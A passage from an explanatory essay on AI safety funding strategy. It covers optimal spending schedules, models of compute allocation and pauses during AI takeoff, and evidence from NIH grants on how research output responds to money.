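An exponent of 0.3 means that the first 20% of a year's research budget produces about 60% of that year's research. At the guessed rates of ageing, the funder loses half of its influence in less than three years, while research takes 23 years to lose half its value. Research may lose value faster than that. Cook and Corlouer suggest that only 1–30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050, which implies a loss of 4–16% a year. Not all safety research was about language models then, but much of it is now.

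Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness:

S = (γ · R^ρ + (1 − γ) · I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The constant γ gives the relative weight of research, and ρ sets how easily research and influence can replace each other. If ρ is 1, a funder with no influence can make up for it with enough research. If ρ is very low, preparedness depends on whichever is scarcer. Cook and Corlouer set ρ to 0.3 because they think the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

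If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the probability of success is

Q = 1/(1 + exp(−l(S − S₀))).

This function has an S-shaped curve. S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is there. Extra preparedness does little good at the bottom of the curve, a lot in the middle, and little again near the top. The funder maximises the probability of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates and discounted for other disasters that could make the work useless:

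U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−dt) dt.

### What the best schedule has to satisfy

A dollar spent this year changes the money, research and influence available in every later year, so the funder has to choose the whole path at once. The mathematics for such problems is called optimal control. It gives each stock a shadow value, v, which is how much one more unit of the stock would add to the final objective. Cook and Corlouer combine these in an expression called the Hamiltonian:

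H = p · Q · e^(−dt) + v_M · dM/dt + v_R · dR/dt + v_I · dI/dt.

The first term is the present moment's direct contribution to the objective. Each of the other terms is the change in one of the three stocks, multiplied by that stock's shadow value.

At the best schedule, small changes in spending cannot raise H. For research this gives

v_M = v_R · η · x^(η−1) · R^α.

The left side is the value of keeping one more dollar, and the right side is the value of the research that dollar would buy. If the right side is larger, the funder should spend more now. The same rule applies to influence.

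The shadow values also have to change over time in a consistent way, with dv/dt = −∂H/∂(stock) for each stock. For money, this means that v_M falls at the rate r, because a dollar held today will have grown by next year. For research,

dv_R/dt = −p · e^(−dt) · ∂Q/∂R − v_R · (α · x^η · R^(α−1) + λ).

Research is useful only if it exists when AGI arrives, so the later a result is produced, the fewer possible arrival dates it can help with and the less it is worth. At the end of the planning period, no money should be left, and further research and influence should be worth nothing.

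A special case makes these conditions easier to interpret. Suppose the funder pays only for research, α is zero, AGI has a constant yearly chance h of arriving, and each unit of research adds equally to the probability of success. Research spending should then grow at the rate

(r − h − d)/(1 − η).

This is Trammell's formula for a single patient funder, with h + d as the discount rate. Each year the funder spends a fraction

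(h + d − η · r)/(1 − η)

of its remaining money. With a return of 8.5% and the guesses above for d and η, the fraction is about 5% if the median wait for AGI is 18 years, 12% if it is 8 years, and 49% if it is 2 years.

### Spending rates as of 2022

Cook and Corlouer solved the full model for three median AGI arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the approximate share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much this schedule improves the objective over spending 4% of capital every year.

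| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5% (+2%) |

By the paper's estimate, funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year on AI risk in 2022, so every entry implied an increase. About half the money went to research and half to influence. The best schedule was generally 5–15% better than spending only the investment returns.

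The gains look modest next to the changes in spending. In the middle case, the funder triples its spending rate and improves its prospects by 15%, partly because, with an exponent of 0.3, tripling the budget raises research output by only 39%. The size of the fund made a much larger difference. In a test on one set of inputs, starting with ten times as much money raised the objective from 0.32 to 0.67, and starting with a tenth as much reduced it to 0.09.

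A richer funder should also spend a larger share of its money each year, because it can quickly reach the steep part of the success curve, where research does the most good. A poorer funder may do better to save until it can afford to get there. For the same reason, a funder who expects AGI soon might sometimes save in case it comes late. Cook and Corlouer found this only in unusual cases, such as when success was almost impossible in 2022 but achievable within a few decades, and other risks were low.

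In November 2022, Cook added a test in which nearly all the inputs were uncertain at once, and looked for simple spending rules that did well across random draws of those inputs. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% of capital a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before that year and 6% after it. He ran few draws and called the results preliminary. They still favour more spending than in 2022, but the rates are much closer to 5% than to 35%.

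A second model by Cook and Corlouer separates work that builds capacity from direct work that uses it up. Capacity includes money, skills, people and trust, and grows by 40% a year at first and 20% later. Direct work, such as adding safety features to current AI systems, loses about 40% of its value each year. The best plan uses 5–10% of capacity a year if the median arrival date is 2030, but at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. Dickens got a similar result when a commenter asked him about labour instead of money. If recruiting and training returned 20% a year and the median date was 2050, his model put everyone into building capacity until 2050.

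In every case of the second model, direct work peaks after the most likely year for AGI. The stated reason is that capacity is still growing faster than the chance of arrival is falling. One reader found this so strange that he wondered whether it counted against the whole model. A funder who follows the plan accepts being badly prepared if AGI comes in the most likely year, in exchange for being much better prepared if it comes late.

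### Research that gets cheaper or more expensive

If the number of results in a field quadruples, the new research it produces from the same budget doubles when α is 0.5 (highly parallel research) and halves when α is −0.5 (highly serial research).

Cook and Corlouer found that both the parallel and serial cases raise early spending compared with α = 0, though one might expect them to shift the spending schedule in opposite directions. The parallel result surprised them less, because early research then works like an investment that makes later research cheaper. They left the serial case for later work.

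The equations offer a possible explanation. If research doesn't age, cumulative research effort can be measured by R^(1−α)/(1−α), which grows at the rate x^η whatever the current stock of research. α therefore affects only how effort translates into useful knowledge. When α is −0.5, doubling the total effort raises R by 59%. The first efforts are the most valuable, so it helps to finish them before the earliest dates at which AGI might arrive. When α is 0.5, doubling the effort quadruples R, so a funder who spends early can move up the success curve quickly and benefit at every later date. Both effects depend on where the field starts on the curve, and a different starting point could reverse the result.

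If it does hold, a funder who is unsure whether safety research is serial or parallel has less reason to wait for an answer. The exponent η still limits how much rushing can achieve. When Cook and Corlouer varied how strongly returns diminish, the optimal level of early spending was higher when they diminished less.

### The guesses behind the results

The model has around 40 inputs that the user can set, and Cook spent only minutes choosing some of them. For the starting money, the writers estimated that people in the effective altruism movement had $32.3 billion to give and that roughly 15% of it was for AI risk. Of the $32.3 billion, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model came out.

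The loss also lowered the growth rate. Cook and Corlouer had calculated that the movement's money was growing by about 20% a year, from $10 billion in 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, the rate is only about 6%. When they tested lower growth rates, the best spending schedule was slower, though still faster than funders' actual spending at the time. Having less money also slows the best schedule. Since 2022, the model has gone from overstating the available money to understating it. Philanthropic giving in 2026 alone equals 40% of the model's starting money, and the holders of AI shares may add far more.

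Some readers doubted that funders could spend at such rates without doing harm. In the equations, there is always another project to fund, slightly less useful than the last. One reader suggested that funders might already be supporting every project that seemed worthwhile on balance, and that lavish spending could damage the movement's reputation. A returns exponent cannot represent either problem, because x^η always rises with x.

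The exponent was also constant over time. Cook and Corlouer noted that in 2022 funders had too few staff to check applications and too few projects that could use large grants. If early grants remove these obstacles, later money will buy more research than the model predicts. It would then be better to make small grants first, to build new organisations, and large ones afterwards.

Even with correct inputs, the computer may not find the best schedule. The best schedule must satisfy the conditions on the shadow values, but so can a schedule that is better than all similar ones and worse than a very different one. The S-shaped curve makes this likely, since rushing to the steep part now and saving to reach it later can each be better than similar schedules. The paper used extra methods to avoid settling on the wrong schedule but could not guarantee that they worked. If a better schedule exists,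 the gains in the table are too low.

### The unit of money

Trammell noticed that the model's fire-alarm comparison depends on the unit of money. After the alarm, the funder can spend some of its savings at the last minute, and Cook and Corlouer assumed that research would then respond very weakly to money, with an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3.

Spending of $100 million a year is 100 when counted in millions, and it yields 100^0.3 = 4.0 units of research before the alarm and 100^0.05 = 1.3 after it. Counted in billions, the same spending is 0.1, and it yields 0.5 units before the alarm and 0.9 after it. Changing the unit of money therefore changes last-minute spending from about a third as productive as earlier spending to almost twice as productive.

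Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after the alarm, so the error doesn't affect them. He had also counted money in millions, which at least makes last-minute research less productive, as he intended. But the error does affect his estimates of what an alarm is worth. He and Corlouer had reported that an alarm that let funders spend 10% of their money over six months would improve the objective by 36%, and that an alarm that let them spend 20% over a year would improve it by 56%. Cook proposed to keep a single exponent in future and multiply the result by a constant, which would solve the problem.

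Trammell reported other mistakes after reading only parts of the model. The appendix on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which helped fund the work, also contains mistakes. For example, its formula for the probability of success lacks the reciprocal, so it gives values above one. These errors may be only in the text, not in the code. Trammell still thought the approach was largely right for someone who can allocate the entire AI safety budget. A funder with only part of the budget has to consider how other funders will respond, which turns the problem into a game. Cook thought that treating the community as a single funder was a good enough approximation, since its members share the goal of avoiding a catastrophe.

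### Arrival dates since 2022

The arrival dates are more out of date than most of the other inputs. When Cook and Corlouer wrote, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus was 2040. Their earliest case gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030, then eight years away. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a more demanding milestone than many definitions of AGI. Dickens's estimate in May 2026 was less extreme, with a median of seven years.

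Earlier arrival dates sharply raise the best spending rate. In the special case with a constant chance of arrival, the best rate is about 13% of capital a year if the median arrival is seven years away, and 49% if it is two years away. Cook and Corlouer's full model generally favoured faster spending than the special case, probably because influence gets more expensive with time. Their earliest case, with a rate of 25–35% a year, is therefore a better guide for late 2026 than their 2040 or 2050 cases, and even that rate may be too low.

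Yet the model is least realistic when time is short. In the model, spending adds to the research stock immediately, but a real grant may take a year or more to produce results because someone has to hire people and run experiments. In Chuzeville's scenario, the field can use less than a seventh of the available money in 2028. If that is roughly right, the field could not carry out a schedule that spends half of all capital in a year, and funders should concentrate on projects that can finish in time.

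### Research by other people

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is probably that it omits outside research. This omission matters especially to anyone who expects AGI to take a long time. They suggest some rough ways to add outside research, but also argue that omitting it matters little at either extreme, because the funder can ignore outside safety research if there is hardly any, and the funder's schedule makes no difference if there is a great deal.

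Between these extremes, outside research could change the schedule in either direction. Suppose the field is near the bottom of the success curve, where the funder's own research does little good. Work by universities and AI companies could move it to the steep part, and the funder should then spend more. If the field is already on the steep part, the same work could move it towards the flat top, where the funder's money would add little.

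## Models in which part of the progress happens anyway

A funder's money may add to, speed up or duplicate the safety research that other people pay for, and a modeller has to decide which to assume. Cook and Corlouer suggest four ways to include outside research in their equations. They call the first two poor approximations and did not build the other two.

### Four ways to include outside research

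The simplest repair is to change the sign of one constant. In the original model, old results lose 3% of their value each year. The research stock could instead grow by 5% a year without any spending, to represent the work of outsiders. But growth in proportion to the stock makes outside research depend on the funder's own past grants. If the funder bought one unit of research in 2026, outsiders would add 0.05 units the next year, and the total would reach about 1.6 units by 2036. This may be roughly right if early grants create a field that academics then join. If universities would have done the same work anyway, the model wrongly counts it as a result of the grants, which makes early spending look more valuable than it is.

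Exponential growth also produces what Cook and Corlouer call a "research explosion". At 5% a year, the stock of research more than quadruples in 30 years with no further spending. They suggest slowing this growth by making outside research proportional to R^β, with β between zero and one. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the stock only doubles the amount of outside research each year, but that amount still depends on the funder's grants.

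The funder can also treat outside research as a risk that its own work will prove unnecessary. If somebody else has a 3% chance each year of solving the problem, the funder adds three percentage points to its discount rate. In the special case with a constant chance of AGI arriving and a median wait of eight years, this raises the best spending rate from 12% to 16% of the remaining money per year. Cook and Corlouer call the method unrealistic because it treats the other group's success as a surprise. A funder that could see the others getting close would adjust its grants long before they finished. The method also ignores partial progress and always favours faster spending, although outside research can be a reason to spend less.

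A third repair adds a separate term, g(t), for outside progress:

dR/dt = x^η · R^α + g(t) + λ · R.

The funder now has to forecast g(t), and in the equation the outsiders' pace doesn't depend on what the funder does. In reality, a university group might change topic once a nonprofit takes up its old one, and an AI company might cut its safety team if philanthropists pay for the same work.

g(t) has no effect on the best schedule if every unit of research adds equally to the probability of success and existing knowledge doesn't change the cost of new research. The last dollar then does the same good however much research the outsiders produce. In Cook and Corlouer's model, units of research don't all add equally to the probability of success, so omitting g(t) matters.

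The last suggestion is a model in which the funder's spending only speeds up progress that would happen anyway. Suppose a result would arrive in 2031 without the funder's money and in 2029 with it. The money then matters only if AGI arrives between those dates. If AGI has not arrived by 2029 and has a 10% chance of arriving each year after that, the probability that the money matters is 19%. In a model without outside research, the result would be useful whenever AGI arrived after 2029, so its estimated value would be about five times as high.

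This version probably fits problems that many groups already work on. It undervalues research that nobody else would have done, because it assumes that funding only makes results arrive sooner.

### Computing power as the budget

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company where some progress happens anyway and some depends on the budget, which is computing power instead of money. The model covers the takeoff period, the months between AI that automates software engineering and AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything. During that time, a regulator chooses how the company divides its processors among capability research (which makes its models stronger), safety research and customers. The regulator aims to minimise the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI.

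Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. If K is the company's total computing power and c is the share in capability research, then

dF/dt = φ(F) · (c · K)^ε.

The function φ(F) is the research productivity of a model with capability F. In the baseline it rises tenfold over the takeoff period, because stronger models do research faster. The exponent ε is 0.5, so a company that halves c still advances at 71% of its former pace.

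The research stock, R, follows a second equation:

dR/dt = σ · y(s).

Here s is the share of computing power in safety research, and σ is the knowledge gained per month when that share is at its usual level, s₀. The function y(s) is the learning multiplier:

y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ) · (s/s₀)^α.

The constant ψ (psi) is the share of learning that needs no dedicated computing power, such as what the company learns by studying models it has already released. The rest depends on computing power, with a returns exponent α that is unrelated to the α in Cook and Corlouer's equations. If ψ is 1, knowledge grows with time alone, as in an exogenous model. If ψ is 0, knowledge grows only while the company pays for dedicated computing power.

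The last equation gives the hazard:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−R).

The term h(F) is the danger of each month with a model of capability F in use. The term k(F) is the danger of each step up in capability, and it doesn't depend on how fast the company takes the step. Knowledge lowers both, and adding 0.69 to R halves the hazard at every later date. If H is the total hazard over the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

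In Gan's baseline, ψ and α are both 0.5 and the usual safety share is 5%. Doubling that share speeds up learning by about 21% (0.5 + 0.5 · √2 ≈ 1.21). Doubling spending in Cook and Corlouer's model, which has an exponent of 0.3, has almost the same effect, a gain of 23%. The models differ much more when spending stops, because research falls to zero in Cook and Corlouer's model but continues at half its usual pace in Gan's. Data from a field whose funding has only changed moderately could therefore fit either model.

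Most of the baseline numbers are judgments or assumptions.

| Input | Baseline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Judgment by the AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgment by the AI Futures Project |
| Probability after a 12-month pause at the start | 40% | AI Futures Project's figure for a government cap on risk, which Gan reads as a pause |
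| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Illustrative, close to the recent growth of Anthropic's compute spending |
| Usual shares for capability research, safety research and customers | 50%, 5%, 45% | Assumption |
| ψ and α | 0.5 each | Assumption |
| σ | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |

At the fitted σ, a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. σ would be 0.117 if the pause left a 30% probability of catastrophe instead of 40%, and 0.060 if it left 50%. The 75% figure is at the high end of published views, since surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. Gan treats it as an upper limit and also runs the model with 25%.

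### Slowing down so that knowledge can accumulate

The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model cannot change when AGI arrives, but the regulator in Gan's model can delay each new level of capability by moving processors out of capability research. The delay allows more safety knowledge to build up before the dangerous levels arrive, even if that knowledge grows only with time, regardless of spending.

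A companion paper with nearly the same equations, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), works out what a month of delay is worth. Let A be the total hazard still ahead, m the knowledge gained in a month, and w the monthly hazard of keeping the current model in use. If the company pauses briefly and then continues exactly as it would have done, each month of pause reduces total hazard by

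m · A − w.

The first part is the benefit of knowing more when the later dangers come. The second is the danger of waiting. At the start of the takeoff period, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe, and w is only 0.002. With safety research at its usual share, m is 0.086, so a month's pause removes 0.117, or about 8%, of the total hazard.

Suppose the company gives all its processors to customers during the pause and none to safety research. Because ψ is 0.5, knowledge still grows at half the usual rate, and the month removes 0.057. About half the benefit of the pause therefore comes from learning that happens without spending on safety research.

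The benefit of a pause shrinks as capability rises, because the current model becomes more dangerous and less of the danger is still to come. With safety research at its usual share, a pause does more harm than good from month 15.9 of the 18 onwards. If knowledge doesn't grow, m is zero and the formula gives only the harm from waiting. If safety research achieves nothing in the scenario, holding capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

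Because the supply of processors keeps growing, a company that pauses has more of them when it resumes, so it passes through the dangerous levels faster. The formula leaves out this effect. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. This result assumes that the danger of advancing rises only in proportion to speed. If very rapid advances were more dangerous than that, the pause could do harm.

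### Who should give up the processors

A regulator who wants more safety research can take processors from customers or from capability research. Taking them from customers doesn't delay any capability, but customers get less service in the meantime. Taking them from capability research delays better models, so knowledge has more time to accumulate but customers wait longer.

Gan compares taking computing power for safety from capability research with taking it from customers, measuring how much hazard each removes per unit of lost service. The comparison starts from a plan where customers have already given up 11.5% of the value of their services during the takeoff period so that the safety share can rise from 5% to 14.8%. From there, moving another unit of computing power out of capability research removes 25% more hazard than moving one away from customers.

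Slowing capability research may also hurt customers more than taking computing power from them directly, because it delays the end of the takeoff period, when capability research no longer needs its processors. If customers can use all of those processors, their share jumps to 95%, and delaying that jump is a large loss. Customers are then the better source of extra computing power for safety. If customers can't use more than their original 45%, they lose little from the delay, and capability research is the better source. The better source switches from capability research to customers when the customer share after takeoff rises above 63.5%.

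The threshold rises with ψ:

| ψ | Extra learning from doubling the safety share | Extra learning from raising it from 5% to 14.8% | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 36% | 63.5% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 18% | 75.2% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 7% | 116.0% |

The customer share can't exceed 100%, so a threshold of 116% means that the regulator should slow capability research whatever customers can use afterwards. This holds even though most safety progress happens anyway, because a month of delay still brings a full month of learning, while nearly tripling the safety share speeds up learning by only 7% when ψ is 0.9.

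A planner who sees that more spending hardly changes research output would need to know whether safety research responds weakly to computing power or achieves little, because the two call for opposite policies. Gan also cuts σ to a tenth of its baseline value and leaves the dangers unchanged. The threshold then falls to 38.2%, so customers should give up the processors even if they could use no more after takeoff than before. Knowledge accumulates too slowly during a delay to outweigh the extra exposure.

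A philanthropist can't order a company to slow down, but can spend money to influence AI developers and governments. If ψ is high, research grants add little, and influence that delays dangerous capabilities becomes more valuable by comparison. Cook and Corlouer considered letting influence push back the arrival date of AGI in their model, but did not build this version. They expected it to make little difference, particularly if AGI was close, because funders would have little power to delay it.

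Other assumptions affect the threshold at least as much as ψ does. The baseline assumes that the value of services to customers grows with the square root of their quantity. The threshold is 240% if value grows with the fourth root, so that extra services add less, and 42.9% if it grows with the power 0.75. If the usual share for capability research is above 64%, capability research is the cheaper source whatever customers can use after takeoff. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 was not for serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for capability research could be below 64%.

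### Why safety research should come early

The best timing follows from the shadow value of knowledge. A small extra amount of knowledge, dR, multiplies every later hazard by 1 − dR. If the hazard still ahead at time t is A(t), the extra knowledge removes A(t) · dR of it. The shadow value of a unit of knowledge is therefore the hazard still ahead:

A(t) = ∫ hazard dt, from t to the end of the takeoff period.

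This value is highest at the start. In the baseline it falls to zero at the end, because the danger ends with the takeoff period.

Customers' use of computing power becomes more valuable over the same months. The company has eight times as many processors at the end as at the start, and its models are much better, so a 1% share of the processors provides far more service. The regulator has a single budget for lost services over the whole period, so it puts the same price, ν, on a unit of lost service at every date. At the best plan, moving a little computing power between safety research and customers brings no gain:

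A · σ · y′(s) = ν · (value of a little more computing power for customers).

Here y′(s) is the extra learning from a small increase in the safety share. With square-root returns in both uses, the equation gives the ratio of the safety share to the customer share, s/i, at each date. The ratio changes at the rate

2 · (growth rate of σ) − 2 · hazard/A − G + 2r − μ · dF/dt,

where G is the growth rate of computing power, r is the discount rate, and μ measures how much better models improve the service. In the baseline σ is constant, so the first term is zero. Of the others, only 2r raises the ratio, and it is tiny compared with G. As long as G is at least 2r and better models don't make services worse, the ratio never rises. The terms in G and r alone make it fall by about 10.5% a month, and the other two speed up the decline.

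The constant ψ does not appear in this formula. For given values of A and ν, the best ratio of safety to customer computing power is proportional to (1 − ψ)², so a planner who expects more progress to happen anyway should buy less safety research, but should still buy it early. Uncertainty about ψ therefore affects the size of the safety budget much more than the order of spending.

Gan calculates how much timing is worth in the scenario. The last three plans in the table all cost customers 11.5% of the value of their takeoff-period services, and none of them delays any capability.

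| Plan | Safety share of computing power | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75.0% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8% until about month 12, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% by about month 15 | 51.0% |

Moving the same sacrifice earlier lowers the risk by a further 6.7 points. Changing the share just once during the takeoff period achieves most of that reduction. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the constant share lowers it to 16.3% and the twelve-stage plan to 13.8%. The search covered only simple plans of these kinds, so a better one may exist. The risk levels depend heavily on the fitted σ. If the 12-month pause left a 30% probability instead of 40%, the twelve-stage plan would leave 43%, and if the pause left 50%, the plan would leave 58%.

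The case for early research is weaker under other assumptions. In the baseline, learning depends on the share of computing power used for safety research, not the amount, so the company learns as much from 10% of its processors in the first month as in the last, when it has eight times as many. If the part of learning that uses computing power instead grows with the square root of the amount, the G in the formula cancels out. The case for early research then depends on the shrinking hazard ahead and the improving services. If danger continues after the takeoff period, A never reaches zero, so the ratio still falls, but more slowly.

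Safety research could also become more productive as models improve, which is what donors who save for AI labour expect. σ would have to rise more than 3.2-fold over the takeoff period to reverse the result, and even that might not be enough. Early knowledge might also become less useful for later models. In Gan's companion paper, the best time for a 12-month pause moves from the start of the takeoff period to month 9.2 if σ triples and half the early knowledge stops being useful. The later pause leaves a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate one. If σ triples but the knowledge keeps its value, pausing immediately is still best.

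Services might also matter less to people who already have plenty of them. In economic growth models where extra consumption becomes less valuable as society gets richer, resources tend to shift towards safety over time. The fixed price ν excludes this effect.

### Choosing a plan before the facts are known

A regulator may have to fix the shares before learning how safety research works. Gan tests this with 13 versions of the technology. They differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, and whether learning depends on the share or the amount of computing power. In some versions, danger continues after the takeoff period, and in three, safety research also advances capability. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it better at research.

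The regulator must choose one constant division of computing power for all 13. Gan measures each choice by its regret, which is how much it raises the probability of catastrophe compared with the best choice if the technology were known. The regulator picks the division with the smallest maximum regret, a criterion called minimax regret.

In the ten versions where safety research does not advance capability, the regret is at most 0.28 percentage points. The productivity of safety research changes a plan's benefits but not its cost, and the affordable plans keep almost the same ranking. A regulator can therefore pick a nearly ideal constant plan without knowing that productivity.

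Misjudging spillovers to capability causes more regret. Regret reaches 5.9 points at the baseline budget when a unit of computing power in safety research also advances capability a fifth as much as a unit in capability research does. Safety research then makes up for part of the capability research it displaces, so development slows less and customers lose less. A regulator who knew about the spillover could therefore set a larger safety share. Learning whether there is a spillover would eliminate the 5.9 points of regret if customers can use all the freed processors. Learning whether safety research is weakly productive would not reduce it.

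All 13 versions have the same ψ, so the exercise doesn't measure the harm from misjudging how much learning would happen anyway. A plan can also have low regret and still leave a high risk. In one version, danger continues at full strength when the takeoff period ends and declines only as knowledge grows. The chosen plan leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe in that version, but its regret is zero because an informed regulator could do no better.

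### Promising both low risk and limited delay

The companion paper examines when a regulator can promise limits on both risk and delay. In the scenario, the monthly hazard must stay below 0.049, which is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late, so the takeoff period can last at most 30 months. Gan then calculates how productive safety research must be, relative to the fitted value, for both promises to hold.

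Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from having the strongest model in use would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. To stay within the limit, the research stock must reach the natural logarithm of 57, or 4.05, before that model arrives. Learning is fastest when all processors go to safety research, which is 20 times the usual share. Because of diminishing returns and free learning, the rate is then only 2.74 times the usual one, or 0.236 a month. At the fitted productivity, reaching 4.05 takes 17.2 months. If productivity is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value, it takes longer than the 30 months available.

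No plan can avoid this minimum, because every plan needs the knowledge. A regulator who can't rule out that safety research has a productivity below 0.57 can promise to meet the limit on risk or the limit on delay, but not both.

A productivity of 0.57 might still not be enough, since a company that did only safety research would never develop the stronger models. Gan describes a plan that works at a productivity of 0.69 or higher. The company gives all its processors to safety research for a year and makes no progress in capability. By then it has four times as many processors, so it can repeat its usual development path with 12.5% of them instead of 50%, and give the rest to safety research. At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe. Customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value of five years of services. Whether a productivity between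 0.57 and 0.69 is enough remains an open question.

These thresholds also depend on ψ, because the company has less power to speed up learning when more of it happens anyway. Repeating the calculation with the same limit on hazard gives a minimum productivity of 0.84 when ψ is 0.75 and 1.16 when ψ is 0.9. At 0.9, no plan can keep both promises even if safety research is as productive as the fitted value. Progress that happens anyway thus strengthens the case for slowing down but makes it harder to promise a short slowdown.

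The 0.57 is relative to a value based on one forecasting group's judgment and Gan's reading of it. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. A regulator would need such a measurement, or at least a credible lower limit, before relying on the threshold.

Both papers also model a single regulated company that follows the plan and has no aims of its own. Rivals appear only in the 12-month limit, which is based on an estimate of how long a competitor would need to catch up if the leader stopped. A real competitor might respond to the leader's slowdown by speeding up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing laboratories and separates three reasons why a company may develop AI too fast: it discounts the future, it ignores danger that falls on others, and it wants to win the contest. The model keeps each company's research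 share constant, so it doesn't test whether competitors would choose to do their safety research early.

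## How strongly research responds to money

A funder can treat research progress as given if extra money produces little extra research, or produces it too late to matter. Cook guessed a returns exponent of 0.3, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.6, but economists have measured how research responds to money in other sciences, most thoroughly in American medical research.

### Why spending and progress rise together

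Comparing spending with results across fields doesn't show how much progress the spending caused, because funders favour fields that already look promising. Gleevec, a leukaemia drug, grew partly out of research on how cells signal to each other. Its success gave both public funders and drug companies a reason to put more money into cell signalling. Grants and patents would then have risen together even if the grants had produced none of the patents.

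The error can be large. Let a field's output be A · X^η, where X is spending and A measures how promising the field is. Suppose funders make X proportional to A^k, and spending varies for no other reason. Anyone who compares fields will then find an exponent of

η + 1/k

instead of η. If a field that is 10% more promising attracts about 20% more money, k is 2, and a true exponent of 0.3 looks like 0.8. When funders favour fields in trouble, such as research on a disease that is spreading, k is negative and the comparison makes money look less useful than it is.

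According to *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, American medical laboratories with more funding publish more papers, and their best paper of the year collects more citations. But the best paper also collects more citations in labs whose extra money arrived after publication, and that money can't have improved the paper. The average paper is about equally influential at every level of funding.

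### Grants decided by luck

To measure the effect of money alone, economists need funding that varies for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses such variation in grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Committees of scientists, each covering one topic, score and rank the applications. Each NIH institute covers a disease area and funds applications in order of their committee rank until its budget runs out. Of two equally good applications, one can therefore be funded and the other rejected because it faced stronger competition in its own committee.

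The economists took the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cutoff and assumed that each had an even chance of being funded. In their example, two research areas each have five applications near the cutoff, worth $2 million apiece, so each area can expect $5 million. One area wins three grants, a windfall of $1 million, while the other wins two and falls $1 million short. In the real data, windfalls in earlier or later years did not predict an area's current funding, as they would have if they reflected lasting promise. Among funded applications near the cutoff, those with better ranks did not lead to more papers or patents.

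An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area produced 2.7 more patents by private companies. This counts all patents on related topics, whether or not they cite NIH research, so it would be zero if the grants had only replaced work that companies would have paid for. At average levels of funding and patenting, the increase corresponds to an exponent of 0.44. For patents that directly cite NIH-funded papers, the exponent is 0.72, but some of those inventions might have appeared without the grants.

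An ordinary regression with the same controls gave 3.6 patents, about a third more. Some of that gap may be a real effect of money. Windfalls come as a surprise after scientists have applied, so they can't draw new people into an area as an announced increase can.

The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error gives a 95% interval from roughly zero to 5.3 patents, or from zero to about 0.9 as an exponent. Cook's whole interval fits inside that range, so the best study of this kind is consistent with his guess but does not confirm it.

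The study by Azoulay and colleagues also can't show whether returns diminish, because it fitted a straight line, in which every $10 million adds the same number of patents. The average research area had $41 million in funding and about 25 related patents. According to the line, the funding produced 11 of these, and the other 14 would have appeared without it. A curve in which patents rise with funding to the power of 0.44 has the same value and slope at that average, but it predicts no patents without funding.

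| Funding | Patents on the straight line | Patents on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 56% of the former number | None |
| Doubles | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Grows sixfold | 3.2 times | 2.2 times |

The straight line resembles Gan's model, in which some learning happens without dedicated spending, and the curve resembles Cook and Corlouer's. The sixfold row corresponds to the recent growth in Coefficient Giving's commitments. The effects of small windfalls are a poor basis for predicting the effects of such a large increase.

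### The least promising grants

Returns diminish steeply if funders can tell good projects from bad ones, because they fund the best first and the last dollar goes to something much worse. Evidence suggests that NIH reviewers can do this only roughly. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes a study of 27 years of awards, in which economists took the 40% of grants with the worst review scores and looked for links to drugs approved since 2000. More than half of those drugs were linked to research that such a cut would probably have removed, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*.

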